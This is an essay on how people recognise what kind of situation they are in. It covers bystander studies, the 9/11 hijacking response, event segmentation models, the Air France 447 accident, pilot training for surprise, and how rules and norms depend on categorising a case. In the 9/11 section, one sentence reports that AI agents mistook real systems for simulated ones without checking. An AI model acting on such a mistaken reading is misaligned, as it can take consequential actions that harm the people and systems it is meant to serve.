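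When viewers knew little about the man and woman, they tended to assume the two were a couple. That is probably a reasonable guess about most men and women arguing in public, but it puts a woman attacked by a stranger at a disadvantage. If she shouts that she doesn't know him, she tells bystanders the fact they are most likely to get wrong.

Who the victim is also seems to matter. In an experiment by Gerald Borofsky, college men were likely to step in when two men fought, but unlikely to when a man was beating a woman. He speculated that the men who held back were getting vicarious gratification, but their inaction seems weak evidence for that. The Society Pages, a sociology site, reports a similar pattern in a study of aggression in bars. Parks, one of the researchers, offered a more mundane explanation, that the incidents in which men harassed women were the least severe.

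Smaller cues can also suggest a relationship. Langsdale and Greenberg (2006), in *The Impact of Situational Cues and Bystander Emotion on Labeling an Event*, showed 210 women a silent video in which a man steps into a woman's path at dusk, they seem to talk, she hands him something, and he leaves. After 10 seconds of talk, viewers were more likely to call it a robbery if he ran off than if he walked, but after 30 seconds, running made no difference. Perhaps the longer talk suggested that the two knew each other, so he could be running for an innocent reason, such as catching a bus. A model that treats cues as independent can't easily explain this. Putting some of the women in a good or bad mood beforehand had little effect.

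### Hijackers who did not want to land

On the morning of 11 September 2001, the people responsible for American airspace had a procedure for hijackings that was based on what hijackers usually want. According to *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), the findings of the official inquiry, the pilot was supposed to report the hijacking by radio or by setting a special code on the transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft to radar. The news would pass from the controller up to the headquarters of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which would ask the Pentagon for fighters to follow five miles behind the airliner and watch it. Airlines trained their crews to give hijackers what they asked for and land the aircraft, because hijackers normally wanted something negotiable, such as asylum or the release of prisoners.

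According to the Commission, this procedure assumed that the aircraft would be easy to find, that there would be time to go through the chain of command, and that the hijackers would not be planning suicide. These assumptions follow from the hijacker's usual role as someone who wants to bargain. He needs people to know where he is, can wait, and has to stay alive. He also leaves the flying to the pilots, so they can still send the code. On 11 September the hijackers flew the aircraft themselves, turned off the transponders on three of the four, and changed the code on the other.

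The controller handling American Airlines Flight 11 lost contact with the pilots at about 8:14. He realised it was a hijacking only when he heard a strange voice on the radio about eleven minutes later. The speaker said they were returning to the airport, as ordinary hijackers might. The controller was right that it was a hijacking, but what he knew about hijackings did not fit how this one would end.

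The Indianapolis controller watching American 77 mistook the kind of emergency he was facing. He saw the aircraft turn off course and vanish from his screen just before nine o'clock. Knowing nothing about the other hijackings, he concluded that it had suffered a serious mechanical or electrical failure and had crashed. At 9:08 his centre asked the Air Force's search and rescue service to look for the aircraft, which was still in the air and flying towards Washington.

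The Commission's timeline makes it possible to separate the time people took to suspect a hijacking from the time they took to tell the military:

| Flight | First sign of trouble | Controllers or managers suspect a hijacking | Air defence hears about the flight | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:14 | 8:25 | 8:38 | 8:46 |
| United 175 | 8:47 | 8:55 | 9:03 | 9:03 |
| American 77 | 8:54 | 9:21 | 9:34 | 9:37 |
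| United 93 | 9:28 | 9:32 | 10:07 | 10:03 |

Recognising the hijackings took about 50 minutes in total over the four flights, and passing the message on took about 69. Recognition was the larger problem only for American 77. With United 93, the controller understood within minutes and FAA headquarters knew by 9:34, but the military first heard about the flight four minutes after it crashed. A manager in New York tried to report that United 175 had also been hijacked, but could not get through to the regional managers because they were discussing a hijacking and refused to be disturbed.

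The two kinds of delay are partly connected. The Indianapolis controller might have recognised the hijacking much sooner if someone had told him about the others. The chain of command was long because its designers expected a hijacking to last for hours, and that expectation slowed the message even after everyone handling it knew that this hijacking was different.

A third possible cause of delay was doubt about whether the emergency was real. When a controller in Boston rang the military's north-eastern air defence sector to ask for fighters, the person who answered asked, "Is this real-world or exercise?" The question was sensible because the military had scheduled a large exercise that day, built around an imagined attack by Russian bombers. The controller said it was neither an exercise nor a test, and the sector began to respond. The general in charge of air defence told the Commission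 that adjusting to the real situation took about 30 seconds. The Commission concluded that the exercise, if anything, helped, because more staff than usual were on duty. The question did little harm because the caller knew the answer. In some later cases, AI agents mistook real systems for simulated ones without such a check.

Once people knew what to look for, they also began to suspect hijackings that hadn't happened. At 9:41 Boston controllers reported Delta 1989 as a possible hijacking. Like the two aircraft that had hit the World Trade Center, it was a Boeing 767 that had left Boston on a long flight west. But its transponder was still on, and nobody had hijacked it.

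### Why bystanders hesitate

While United 93 was still in the air, controllers in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters and offered to contact a nearby base. The FAA's command centre told them that people well above them had to make that decision and were working on it. The Cleveland controllers had recognised the emergency, but they didn't act because the decision belonged to somebody else.

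The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley treated interpreting an event as an emergency as a separate step in deciding to help. In their model, which Langsdale and Greenberg summarise, a bystander has to notice that something is happening, interpret it as an emergency, decide that he is responsible for helping, work out how to help, and do it. Latané and Darley developed the model after the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, when newspapers reported that 38 people had watched and done nothing. Lumen Learning's *Group Behavior* notes that *The New York Times* later admitted that its story "grossly exaggerated the number of witnesses and what they had perceived", though the experiments don't depend on the story.

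In the best known of these experiments, students were filling in forms when smoke began to enter the room. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it. Other students waited in groups of three. If each had decided independently and been as likely to report the smoke as a lone student, someone would have reported it in 98% of groups. According to doc.surf's *Bystander effect*, nobody reported the smoke in five of the eight groups, even when it was making them cough. Nobody in those groups suggested that there was a fire, and some thought the air-conditioning was leaking.

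In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) removed most of the doubt about what was happening. Students heard another student apparently having an epileptic seizure. Each believed they were the only listener, or that one or four others were also listening, but could not see or hear how anyone else reacted. Before the victim's voice was cut off, 85% of those who thought they were alone had gone for help, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

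This looks at least as bad for the victim as the smoke-filled room, but it isn't. Suppose the other listeners had been real and equally likely to help. The chance that at least one person would go for help is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is each person's chance of helping and n is the number of listeners. With one listener it is 85%. With two it is 1 − 0.38², or 86%, and with five it is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. Each person did less, but the victim's chances hardly changed.

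The groups in the smoke-filled room did much worse than a lone student, probably because they could see one another. Each student was worried but tried to look calm, and took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. If people are mistaken only about whose job it is to help, someone else may still step in, but a mistake about what is happening can spread to everyone present. However, some students may have thought of the air-conditioning only when the researchers later asked why they had just sat there.

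*Bystander reactions to a violent theft crime in Jerusalem* (1976) found some evidence that the two processes happen in the order Latané and Darley proposed. Bad examples from other bystanders slowed helping, and the mere presence of others reduced it. The effects of the bad examples appeared first.

If ambiguity is much of the problem, removing it should make the presence of other people matter less. Russell Clark and Larry Word tested this in 1972 by having students overhear a workman fall off a ladder in the next room. When he cried out in pain, he got help every time, whether the students were alone, in pairs or in groups of five. When they heard the fall but no cry, he got help only about 30% of the time. The cry made it clear there had been an accident, but it also made the accident sound worse, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the difference was due to clarity.

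The same problem affects the largest review. In 2011 Peter Fischer and his colleagues combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect. The reduction was smaller when the emergency was dangerous or the attacker was present. Fischer and his colleagues suggest that people recognise dangerous emergencies faster and more clearly. It could also be true, as SPSP, a society of social psychologists, mentions, that having other people around makes it safer to confront someone violent, which has nothing to do with recognition.

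### Fights on camera

Most of these experiments used mild or simulated emergencies and a few bystanders, some of whom the researchers had told to do nothing. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019), in *Would I be Helped?*, instead watched security camera footage of 219 real conflicts in the centres of Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. They counted a bystander as intervening for making calming gestures, getting between the people fighting, pulling an aggressor away, or comforting or helping a victim.

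At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts, and an average of 3.8 did so. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds of intervention by about 1.1, so ten more would multiply them by about 2.6. The researchers found no reliable difference in intervention between the three cities, even though people in Cape Town feel much less safe.

Philpot and colleagues make clear that this doesn't refute the bystander effect. There were about 16 bystanders per conflict, and three quarters of them did nothing. The footage can't show whether the same people would have been more willing to help alone, but it shows that someone in trouble on a busy street at night can reasonably expect someone in the crowd to help.

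The figure is higher than in earlier work. One study of police files found that bystanders tried to calm things down in only 10.8% of incidents, though another found that they intervened in 73.8%. Police files also leave out much of what happens. Philpot and colleagues counted everyone except the first two people in the conflict as a bystander, so some of those who stepped in may have been friends of those two. A friend has less doubt about what is going on and more reason to get involved.

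The footage also contains few of the situations that people find hardest to judge. Camera operators started recording when they saw signs of anger or aggression, so someone had already recognised the conflict. The researchers then left out robberies and thefts, in which the offender has a reason to make everything look normal. The 90.9% is therefore a good estimate for open fights in city centres, but we can infer very little from it about ambiguous cases such as the quiet man with a strip of metal.

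### When clear cases become rare

What people count as an emergency also depends on what they have seen lately. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked 21 students whether each of 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue ones rarer for some of the students. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they would have called purple at the start. The others, who saw as many blue dots as before, did not change how they judged the dots.

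In further experiments, the effect persisted even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, and paid some of them for consistency. When blue dots became more common, people instead counted a narrower range of shades as blue. The effect also appeared when people judged whether faces were threatening, and when they decided which of 240 proposed studies were too unethical to allow. As the clearly unethical proposals became rarer, people rejected more of the doubtful ones.

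Part of the explanation may be that people expect to use both answers fairly often and adjust their standard when one of them hardly comes up. Paying them to be consistent should have discouraged this, but they may not notice that they are doing it. Either way, people judged the same dot or proposal differently, and it would be a serious problem if a police officer or a member of an ethics committee did the same.

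The shift goes in the wrong direction for someone judging an uncertain case. In the town where 40% of forced doors are thefts, Bayes' rule gave a 0.50 probability that the man who answers calmly was a thief. If better locks cut that share to 10%, the probability falls to 0.14, so the woman should become less suspicious of men like him. If she behaved like Levari's students, she would become more suspicious and might conclude that the locks had made no difference.

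The air traffic controllers seem to have had the opposite problem. By 2001, eight years had passed since the last hijacking that involved controllers, FAA managers and the military together, and the controller in Indianapolis mistook a hijacking for a crash. But he wasn't looking for hijackings. Levari's students saw one dot at a time and answered the same question about each, so they could hardly overlook anything. By contrast, Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues found in 2005 that people searching cluttered pictures for an object miss it more often when it is rarely there. Rarity may therefore make people worse at noticing a kind of event, and also readier to see it in whatever they do notice. A guard at a quiet warehouse could miss a burglar on one screen while calling the police about a cleaner on another.

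## Novel contexts, and how a wrong reading is given up

A guard who has mistaken a cleaner for a burglar can correct himself if he notices that the man on his screen is emptying a bin. His current interpretation is his *frame*, and replacing it when it doesn't fit is *reframing*. He first has to notice that the frame doesn't fit, then find a better one. Finding a better one is easy if he has often seen cleaners at night and harder if the situation is new to him.

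### Noticing that a frame no longer fits

In 2007 Jeffrey Zacks and four colleagues proposed *event segmentation theory*, which explains how people divide continuous activity into events. A person keeps a mental model of the current event and uses it to predict the next few moments. While the predictions are roughly right, the model stays as it is, so a brief distraction doesn't disturb it. When the predictions suddenly become much less accurate, the person drops the model and builds another from what is now in view and stored event schemas. The person experiences this as the end of one event and the beginning of the next.

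Prediction error can expose a wrong frame only if the right one would have led to different expectations. Suppose the woman at the window has decided that the man at the car door owns the car. She expects him to open the door, pick up his keys and lock the car again. If he pulls out the radio and walks off with the door open, her predictions fail, and she has a reason to reinterpret the scene as a theft. But if he gets in and drives away, she may notice nothing wrong, because an owner might do the same.

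Some event boundaries are also vaguer than others. Radvansky and Zacks point out that an inning of baseball has an exact beginning and end, but a student party may not. In an emergency, an engine explosion marks a boundary for everyone on board, whereas a slow fuel leak may never produce a moment of surprise.

Researchers usually find the boundaries people perceive by asking them to watch a film and press a button whenever one meaningful unit ends and another begins. In 2011 Zacks and three colleagues paused films of everyday activities and asked viewers to predict what they would see five seconds later. Viewers were less accurate when a boundary fell within those five seconds. The theory predicts this result, but the experiment doesn't show that prediction errors cause people to perceive a boundary. More tends to change at boundaries, and people may be responding to the change itself.

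A 2013 experiment by Anna Schapiro and colleagues is harder for the theory to explain. People watched a long sequence of 15 abstract pictures, which the researchers had secretly arranged in three groups of five. Each picture could be followed by any of four others, all equally likely, and most of these were in its own group. Someone who had learned the sequence perfectly would therefore find all four equally surprising. Yet people tended to mark a boundary when the sequence moved from one group to the next.

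A defender of the prediction-error theory could reply that people were predicting the group rather than the picture. In this arrangement, the sequence leaves a group on only one step in ten, so a change of group is surprising even if the particular picture is not. This reply may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because people will have failed to predict something at almost any boundary.

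### A known kind or a new one

Once a frame has failed, a person can turn to another kind he already knows or conclude that he is facing a new one. *Latent-cause models* describe this choice mathematically. Like John Anderson's rational model, described earlier, they sort experience into clusters and allow the number of clusters to grow. Each cluster stands for a hidden cause that produces the observable cues. The prior weight of a known kind is the number of past cases in it, N, and a constant, α, is the weight of a kind the person has never met:

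P(known kind | x) = N × P(x | known kind) ÷ total

P(new kind | x) = α × P(x | new kind) ÷ total

The total is the sum of these products over every kind, including the new one.

Take a pilot who remembers 40 routine stretches of flight and 2 cases of a known fault, and set α at 1. A warning now flickers on and off. This almost never happens in routine flight, and the known fault usually produces a steady warning. A new kind comes with no definite expectations, so it gives a modest probability to nearly anything. With invented likelihoods, the result is:

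| | Weight | Likelihood of the flicker | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine flight | 40 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 31% |
| Known fault | 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 31% |
| New kind | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 38% |

The new kind is now the most likely, at 0.05/0.13 (about 38%), even though it had the smallest weight. But there is still a 62% chance that the pilot is facing something he knows, so he would be rash to stop considering the known fault. If a second, independent cue has the same three likelihoods, the probability of the new kind rises to 75%.

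In this formula, more experience makes a new kind less likely. For a pilot with 400 routine stretches and 20 cases of the fault, the probability of a new kind after the same flicker is only 6%. That is reasonable if the extra experience has covered most of what can happen. But a veteran may also know more exactly how the familiar fault looks, which would make the flicker less likely under that fault and a new kind more likely.

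*Structured Event Memory* (Franklin, Norman and colleagues, 2020) combines this reasoning with event segmentation. In the model, each event schema is a small neural network that learns to predict the next scene from earlier ones. If a schema predicts a scene badly, the scene has a low likelihood under that schema, which by Bayes' rule makes a change of event more probable. The model also gives extra weight to the event already under way, since most moments belong to the same event as the moment before. In the pilot's case, an extra weight of 20 for routine flight would raise its probability to 40% and lower that of the new kind of situation to 33%. He would carry on as before after one flicker, but after a second the probability of routine flight would be below 2%.

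This extra weight stops the pilot from changing his mind at every odd reading, but it also delays him when the situation really has changed. The model keeps only the most probable event at each moment, which makes the calculation manageable. A person who worked this way would lose track of how close in probability the alternatives had been.

In 2024, Tan Nguyen and colleagues trained a related model on 18 hours of film of everyday activities and compared how it divided another 3.5 hours into events with how people did. One version began a new event when its prediction error was high. The other did so when its predictions became uncertain, whether or not anything surprising had happened. Both matched human judgements fairly closely, and the second matched them somewhat better. This suggests that people may drop a frame when they become unsure what to expect, even if no prediction has failed.

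A gradual change can be harder to recognise as a new situation than an abrupt one. Samuel Gershman and colleagues (2013) taught rats that a tone signalled a shock, then stopped the shocks either abruptly or by making them gradually rarer. The rats' fear was more likely to return after the abrupt change. On the latent-cause account, the rats treat an abrupt stop as a new situation and keep the old memory intact, while a gradual stop alters that memory. This helps a rat that no longer needs to fear the tone. But gradual change could mislead an operator watching a machine fail slowly, because each reading is close enough to the last for him to stretch his idea of normal to include it.

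### How people protect a wrong frame

These models calculate what the evidence supports, but people also influence which evidence they get. Gary Klein and three colleagues made this central to *A Data–Frame Theory of Sensemaking* (2007). A few cues suggest a frame, which guides what people look for and what they treat as relevant. When a cue doesn't fit, they may add detail to the frame, question it, compare it with another, look for a replacement, or keep it by explaining the cue away.

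Explaining cues away is often sensible, because sensors fail and witnesses make mistakes. But it can mislead a person who excuses each cue separately. Suppose the woman sees four odd things, each of which happens in a fifth of lockouts and half of thefts. Each is only 2.5 times as likely in a theft, so it is easy to dismiss. If they are independent among lockouts and among thefts, all four together are 2.5⁴, or about 39, times as likely in a theft. She could find a plausible excuse for every cue and still almost certainly be wrong about the man.

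People may also look only for cues their frame leads them to expect. If the woman thinks the man is a thief and checks whether he is working quickly, she learns little, because an owner standing in the cold would work quickly too. Asking him what is on the back seat would be a better test, because she would expect different answers from an owner and a thief.

Véronique De Keyser and David Woods (1990) described several forms of *fixation*, a failure to revise an assessment as the situation changes. Some operators hold on to one diagnosis, some try many but never the right one, and some insist that nothing serious is wrong. The operator who tries many looks open-minded, so a colleague may not notice that he is stuck.

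In *The Dynamics of Action-Oriented Problem Solving* (2009), Jenny Rudolph and two colleagues examined this problem in anaesthesia, using evidence from 39 trainee doctors in a simulated operation. A blockage in the breathing tube, which can look like several other problems, was making the patient hard to ventilate. Some trainees fixed on one diagnosis and kept treating it, and a few stalled without settling on any. Others moved from one possibility to another without testing any thoroughly, which the researchers called diagnostic vagabonding. The most successful settled on a plausible diagnosis early, acted on it, and gave it up when the patient didn't respond.

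Rudolph and her colleagues then built a computer model to explain these patterns. In the model, a diagnosis becomes more plausible as the doctor finds support for it, but treating the patient and watching the result takes time. A doctor who drops diagnoses too easily never completes a test, while one who becomes too confident ignores the result. Advice to "keep an open mind" could therefore help the overconfident doctor but harm the one who switches too easily. The study is only suggestive, because it used a single scenario and the researchers developed the model from the behaviour it was meant to explain.

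### Air France 447

The crew of Air France 447, whose speed sensors iced over above the Atlantic, had to change their frame twice in less than a minute. The Airbus was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air safety investigators, the captain left the cockpit to rest at about 2:02 in the morning. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat, who had 807 hours on this type of aircraft, was flying. His colleague on the left had 4,479 hours. They were crossing a belt of tropical storms, and the pilot flying was worried about turbulence and wanted to climb. Nobody mentioned that ice crystals might block the speed sensors.

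| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects after ice blocks the sensors, and the co-pilot on the right takes control |
| 2:10:10 | A stall warning sounds briefly |
| 2:10:16 | The other co-pilot says, "we've lost the speeds" |
| 2:10:36 | The left-hand display shows a correct speed again, 223 knots |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds |
| About 2:11:06 | All three displayed speeds agree, at 185 knots |
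| About 2:11:42 | The captain returns, and the stall warning stops |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea |

When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft rolled to the right. The pilot flying made large corrections and also pulled the nose up, from about 2.5 to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed and lost speed. His colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb.

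By the time the second stall warning began, the main problem had shifted from the sensors to the stall. An aircraft *stalls* when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to provide enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. When the captain came in, it was descending at around 10,000 feet a minute.

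None of them mentioned a stall or the warning. The BEA thinks the pilot flying may have believed they were going too fast, because a message on the display gave a maximum speed but no minimum, an arrow beside the speed indicated acceleration, and the air was noisy. The shaking that precedes a stall can also feel like the effect of excessive speed. Fifty-one seconds after the second warning began, he said he had the impression they "have speed". He cut the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

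If he did hold this frame, he had ways to explain away the stall warning. In the normal control mode, the flight computers prevent an Airbus from stalling, and he may not have realised that the aircraft had left that mode. The warning had already sounded and stopped. The bars on his display that guide a pilot's movements had also reappeared, and they indicated that he should raise the nose. But BEA can only infer what he was thinking, and can't rule out that he failed to register the warning at all. Another alarm had been sounding for 34 of the 46 seconds before the stall warning.

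The warning later became misleading. It stopped whenever the readings of the wing's angle to the air became invalid, which happened at extreme angles and very low measured speeds. When the pilot flying pushed the nose down at about 2:12:17, the readings became valid and the warning returned. Anyone judging his actions by the warning could have concluded that he was making things worse, although he had begun to do the right thing.

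Event segmentation theory fits the beginning of this sequence well. The pilots noticed at once that the routine flight had ended, and within about ten seconds they knew the speed readings were wrong. They had more trouble finding a frame for the new situation. The co-pilot on the left changed the source of the speed data, asked "what is that", and began calling the captain. He seems to have had no frame that fitted, and his colleague may have had the wrong one.

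### What the crew had practised

All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in an A330 simulator, and the pilot flying had done so only four months earlier. But the exercise differed from the accident in several ways:

| | Simulator exercise | Flight 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase of flight | Just after take-off | Cruise at 35,000 feet |
| Control mode | Normal, with protection against stalling | Alternate, without that protection |
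| Warnings | None | Several alarms and a series of messages |

If each of these differences multiplied similarity by 0.3, as in the car-door example, the remembered exercise's similarity to the real event would be only 0.027. The exercise also gave the crew little practice at recognising the fault from a mixture of warnings. BEA thinks the contrast between the silent exercise and the many messages on the flight may explain why the crew didn't connect the two.

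Their briefing booklet listed the stall warning as a useful aid when speeds are unreliable, and mentioned overspeed alarms as a possible source of confusion. The pilot flying may have reversed this advice, doubting a real stall and believing in an overspeed that wasn't happening. Pilots who have read a fact in a briefing evidently can't always use it while an aircraft is rolling in the dark.

Air France also knew that the sensors were a problem. Its crews had reported nine cases in long-haul Airbuses between May 2008 and March 2009, and the airline found six more in its flight data after the accident. It told its pilots about the problem in November 2008 but did not repeat the procedure. The first batch of replacement sensors reached the airline six days before the crash.

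### The thirteen other crews

The BEA had reports and recorded data from the thirteen other crews who lost reliable airspeed in cruise. Four of these crews failed to identify the situation. Two of the four suspected the sensors for the wing's angle, and the other two thought the speeds were "erroneous" rather than "unreliable". The summary by Clewley and Nixon can be read as counting the two crews who suspected the sensors separately from the four.

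The two crews who called the speeds erroneous knew they couldn't trust the figures, and their mistake was partly one of labelling. In interviews and reports from a partly overlapping set of 17 events, some other crews said they hadn't used the procedure for unreliable airspeed because they were sure the speeds were wrong. They thought its title referred only to doubtful speeds.

BEA found no sign that even the nine crews who identified the situation applied the procedure. All thirteen crews still kept their aircraft within safe limits and, apart from deliberate descents, generally stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude. A simulation of Air France 447 similarly suggests that if the pilot flying had made no inputs in the first 49 seconds, the aircraft would have rolled further to the left, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little.

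These cases count against a simple version of the claim that categorisation drives behaviour. The other crews avoided a stall even when they failed to identify the fault, and identifying it didn't lead them to use the procedure. A crew could get through safely by holding the aircraft steady until the ice cleared, whatever they called the problem. Failing to recognise the stall was much more dangerous, because the pilot flying was making it worse and had to reverse what he was doing.

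An earlier incident supports this distinction. In November 2003, ice blocked at least two speed sensors on an A330 flown by the Brazilian airline TAM. Both pilots pulled the nose up, one as far as the control would go, and the aircraft reached 13 degrees nose-up. They were as rough on the controls as the Air France pilot, at least at first, but when the stall warning sounded, they pushed the nose down hard. Their altitude varied by less than 600 feet. BEA left this case out of the thirteen because it had no report from the crew, so we don't know whether they recognised a stall or simply reacted to the alarm.

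### Startle, automation and display design

Startle is the most obvious alternative to an explanation based on categorisation. The flight had been calm until an alarm went off, at night and near storms that already worried the pilot flying. The BEA considers that startle and emotional shock can explain his first violent movements. It finds startle a weaker explanation for why he kept pulling, and also considers other possible causes, such as his earlier wish to climb and his absorption in controlling the roll. Startle and a wrong frame can easily occur together, because a frightened person has less attention for checking his interpretation.

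Automation may have contributed more gradually. Airline pilots rarely fly by hand at high altitude, where the controls need a lighter touch. The change of control mode also made the aircraft respond unusually in roll. An internal Air France review in 2006 had found that the flying skills of some long-haul pilots were weak. Pilots who expect the computers to prevent a stall also have a reason to doubt a stall warning. They are mistaken about how the aircraft works. Radvansky and Zacks call a person's understanding of how a device works a *system model*, and distinguish it from a model of the event now under way. A pilot with the wrong system model could notice every cue and still misinterpret the event.

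The display did not tell the crew that the airspeeds were unreliable, although the computers had changed control mode after a check designed to detect iced sensors. The pilots had to infer a single cause from a list of its effects. The guidance bars kept disappearing and returning, and neither pilot could easily see the other's control stick. The design can explain why a mistake was likely on this aircraft, but the thirteen other crews had broadly similar displays and avoided a stall.

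The way the crew worked together also matters. The captain had left without clearly naming his deputy in front of both co-pilots, and the more experienced man took the lead informally. Neither explained his intentions once the trouble began. If the pilot flying had said he thought they were going too fast, his colleague might have disagreed, giving them two frames to compare.

Comparing one accident with the thirteen incidents can't separate these explanations. All the crews faced poor displays and most had similar warnings, so those conditions alone don't explain the crash. The long nose-up input and the failure to accept the stall warning better distinguish the accident from the incidents. But BEA found that many other crews had also considered their stall warnings inconsistent with the situation, so disbelief was common and became fatal only when combined with the climb. The evidence supports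 categorisation as an important part of the explanation, especially after 2:10:51, alongside the others.

### Training for surprise

Airlines can't rehearse every form a fault may take, as BEA accepts for unreliable airspeed, but they can make the usual exercises less predictable. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Stephen Casner and two colleagues tested what predictable training achieves. Eighteen airline pilots were given an aerodynamic stall, a dangerous change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. They faced each event both in the form familiar from training and in a less expected form.

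The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when the events came in the familiar form, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the events came unexpectedly. They knew what to do, so the difficulty lay in recognising the event or in carrying out the response under surprise. This couldn't show up in the familiar tests, because a pilot who knows that a stall is coming doesn't have to work out what is happening.

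Annemarie Landman and colleagues tested a remedy in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018). Two groups of ten pilots practised handling control failures in a simulated aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. For one group the failures were predictable, while the other had varied scenarios and less warning. The second group took longer to identify failures during practice, but showed better understanding and performed better in a later surprise test that required them to apply what they had learned. The groups didn't differ reliably in two control tests, so the advantage is unlikely to reflect a general difference in skill.

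An instructor who judged training by how quickly pilots improved during the session would have preferred the less effective method. One explanation, based on the exemplar model, is that varied practice gives pilots more diverse cases to compare with a new one. Practice at diagnosis could also have helped, whatever cases the pilots stored in memory. But the experiment had only ten pilots in each group and tested them soon after practice, so an airline can't infer from it how large the benefit will be or whether it will last until the next emergency.

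In a further trial, published in 2020, Landman and colleagues taught pilots a routine for recovering from surprise, in which the pilot calms down, observes the situation, outlines the problem and then leads the response. Pilots who had learned the routine made better decisions than a comparison group, but some focused on the routine when they should have been dealing with an immediate problem. Such a routine takes time, and a pilot whose aircraft is already climbing towards a stall may have only a few seconds.

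The emergency procedure for unreliable airspeed avoids some of this difficulty. It begins with fixed pitch and thrust settings, which the pilot can apply from memory without knowing which sensor is wrong or why. These keep the aircraft flying safely while the crew work out what has failed. The pilot must still recognise that the speeds are unreliable, and Air France's instructions also required him to judge that the fault was endangering the flight. In 2008, when the airline asked about incidents in cruise, Airbus had replied that they did not meet this condition.

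## Why following a rule depends on recognising the case

The pitch and thrust settings in the emergency procedure were no help to Air France in judging whether its incidents in cruise were cases the procedure was for. Most rules for action have the same two parts:

If the situation is of kind K, do A.

However carefully someone writes a rule's instructions, they don't settle whether the present situation is one the rule covers. The writer can add a description of the situations it covers, but somebody then has to judge whether the description fits. This is true of etiquette, criminal law, checklists and the written rules that companies give to AI systems.

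In *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, Dekker (2003) favours the view that procedures "cannot dictate their own application" and that using them well takes skill. He contrasts this with the view that a certain checklist simply applies whenever a certain situation occurs. His example is the checklist that airline crews complete before landing. Most of its items are mechanical, such as lowering the wheels, and a computer could do them. Dekker thinks nobody has fully automated the checklist because landing approaches differ in timing, workload and priorities, so the crew have to judge when to do what.

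### The logic of appropriateness

In *Rediscovering Institutions* (1989), James March and Johan Olsen argued that much behaviour in organisations and politics consists of following rules of this kind. On their account, a person answers three questions, usually without putting them into words: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this? They called this the *logic of appropriateness* and contrasted it with a *logic of consequences*, in which a person lists her options, works out what each would lead to, and picks the one whose results she likes best.

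Klein's model of fire commanders is mostly about the situation, but the question about identity also matters because different rules can apply to people who recognise the same situation. Suppose the woman at the window and an off-duty police officer who lives next door both recognise a car theft. She rings the police and stays indoors, while he goes down and stops the man.

Ole Jacob Sending argued in 2002 that if rules and identities determine what people do, the theory has difficulty explaining how anyone breaks with a rule or changes it. In 2005 Kjell Goldmann argued that the two logics overlap, and that it is unclear whether they are competing theories or two ways of describing the same behaviour. For example, a woman who keeps a promise to her son may be thinking both of what a mother should do and of how upset he would be if she broke it. March and Olsen accepted that most actions involve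 both logics.

The theory is also too easy to apply in hindsight. If the woman at the window goes back to bed, we can say that she saw a private matter and acted as a person who minds her own business. To test the theory, an experimenter needs to change what kind of situation people think they are in without changing the payoffs.

### One game with two names

Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross did this in *The Name of the Game* (2004). They had Stanford students play several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for money. In each round, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The researchers told some students the game was called the Community Game and others that it was called the Wall Street Game. The rules and payoffs were identical.

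About two thirds of the students cooperated in the first round when the game was called the Community Game, compared with about one third when it was called the Wall Street Game. The name also made a large difference over the game as a whole. Advisers in the students' residences had earlier named those they thought most and least likely to cooperate, but these nominations did not predict what the students did. The researchers found much the same with Israeli pilots, whose instructors made the predictions.

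The label mattered, but the experiment doesn't show that students stopped thinking about consequences. The result of cooperating depends on what the other player does, so a student who heard "Community Game" may have expected her partner to cooperate and decided it was worth cooperating too.

Tore Ellingsen and three colleagues tried to separate these explanations in 2012. They again found more cooperation in a Community Game than in a Stock Market Game when both players chose at the same time. The difference disappeared when one player moved first and the other could see the move, and when only one player controlled their own choice. If the word "community" simply made people want to cooperate, it should have kept some of its effect in these versions. The researchers concluded that labels mainly change what people expect of each other. So how players categorise the game matters partly because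 they assume their partners categorise it the same way.

### How a category activates a norm

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people use a few cues to interpret a situation as a known kind, such as a market or a gift between friends. This brings to mind a script, which includes the norms for that kind of situation. People then prefer to follow a norm provided that they expect enough others to follow it in such situations and believe that enough others think they ought to follow it. A person who doesn't recognise the situation may therefore break a norm that she knows and accepts.

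Bicchieri also gives a formula for how an active norm changes a choice. In a simplified version, which considers only a person's own breaches, it is

value of an action = payoff − k × (largest loss the breach causes someone else)

where k is how much the person cares about the norm. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. A lone defector then costs the other player 3. If k is 1, the values are:

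| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
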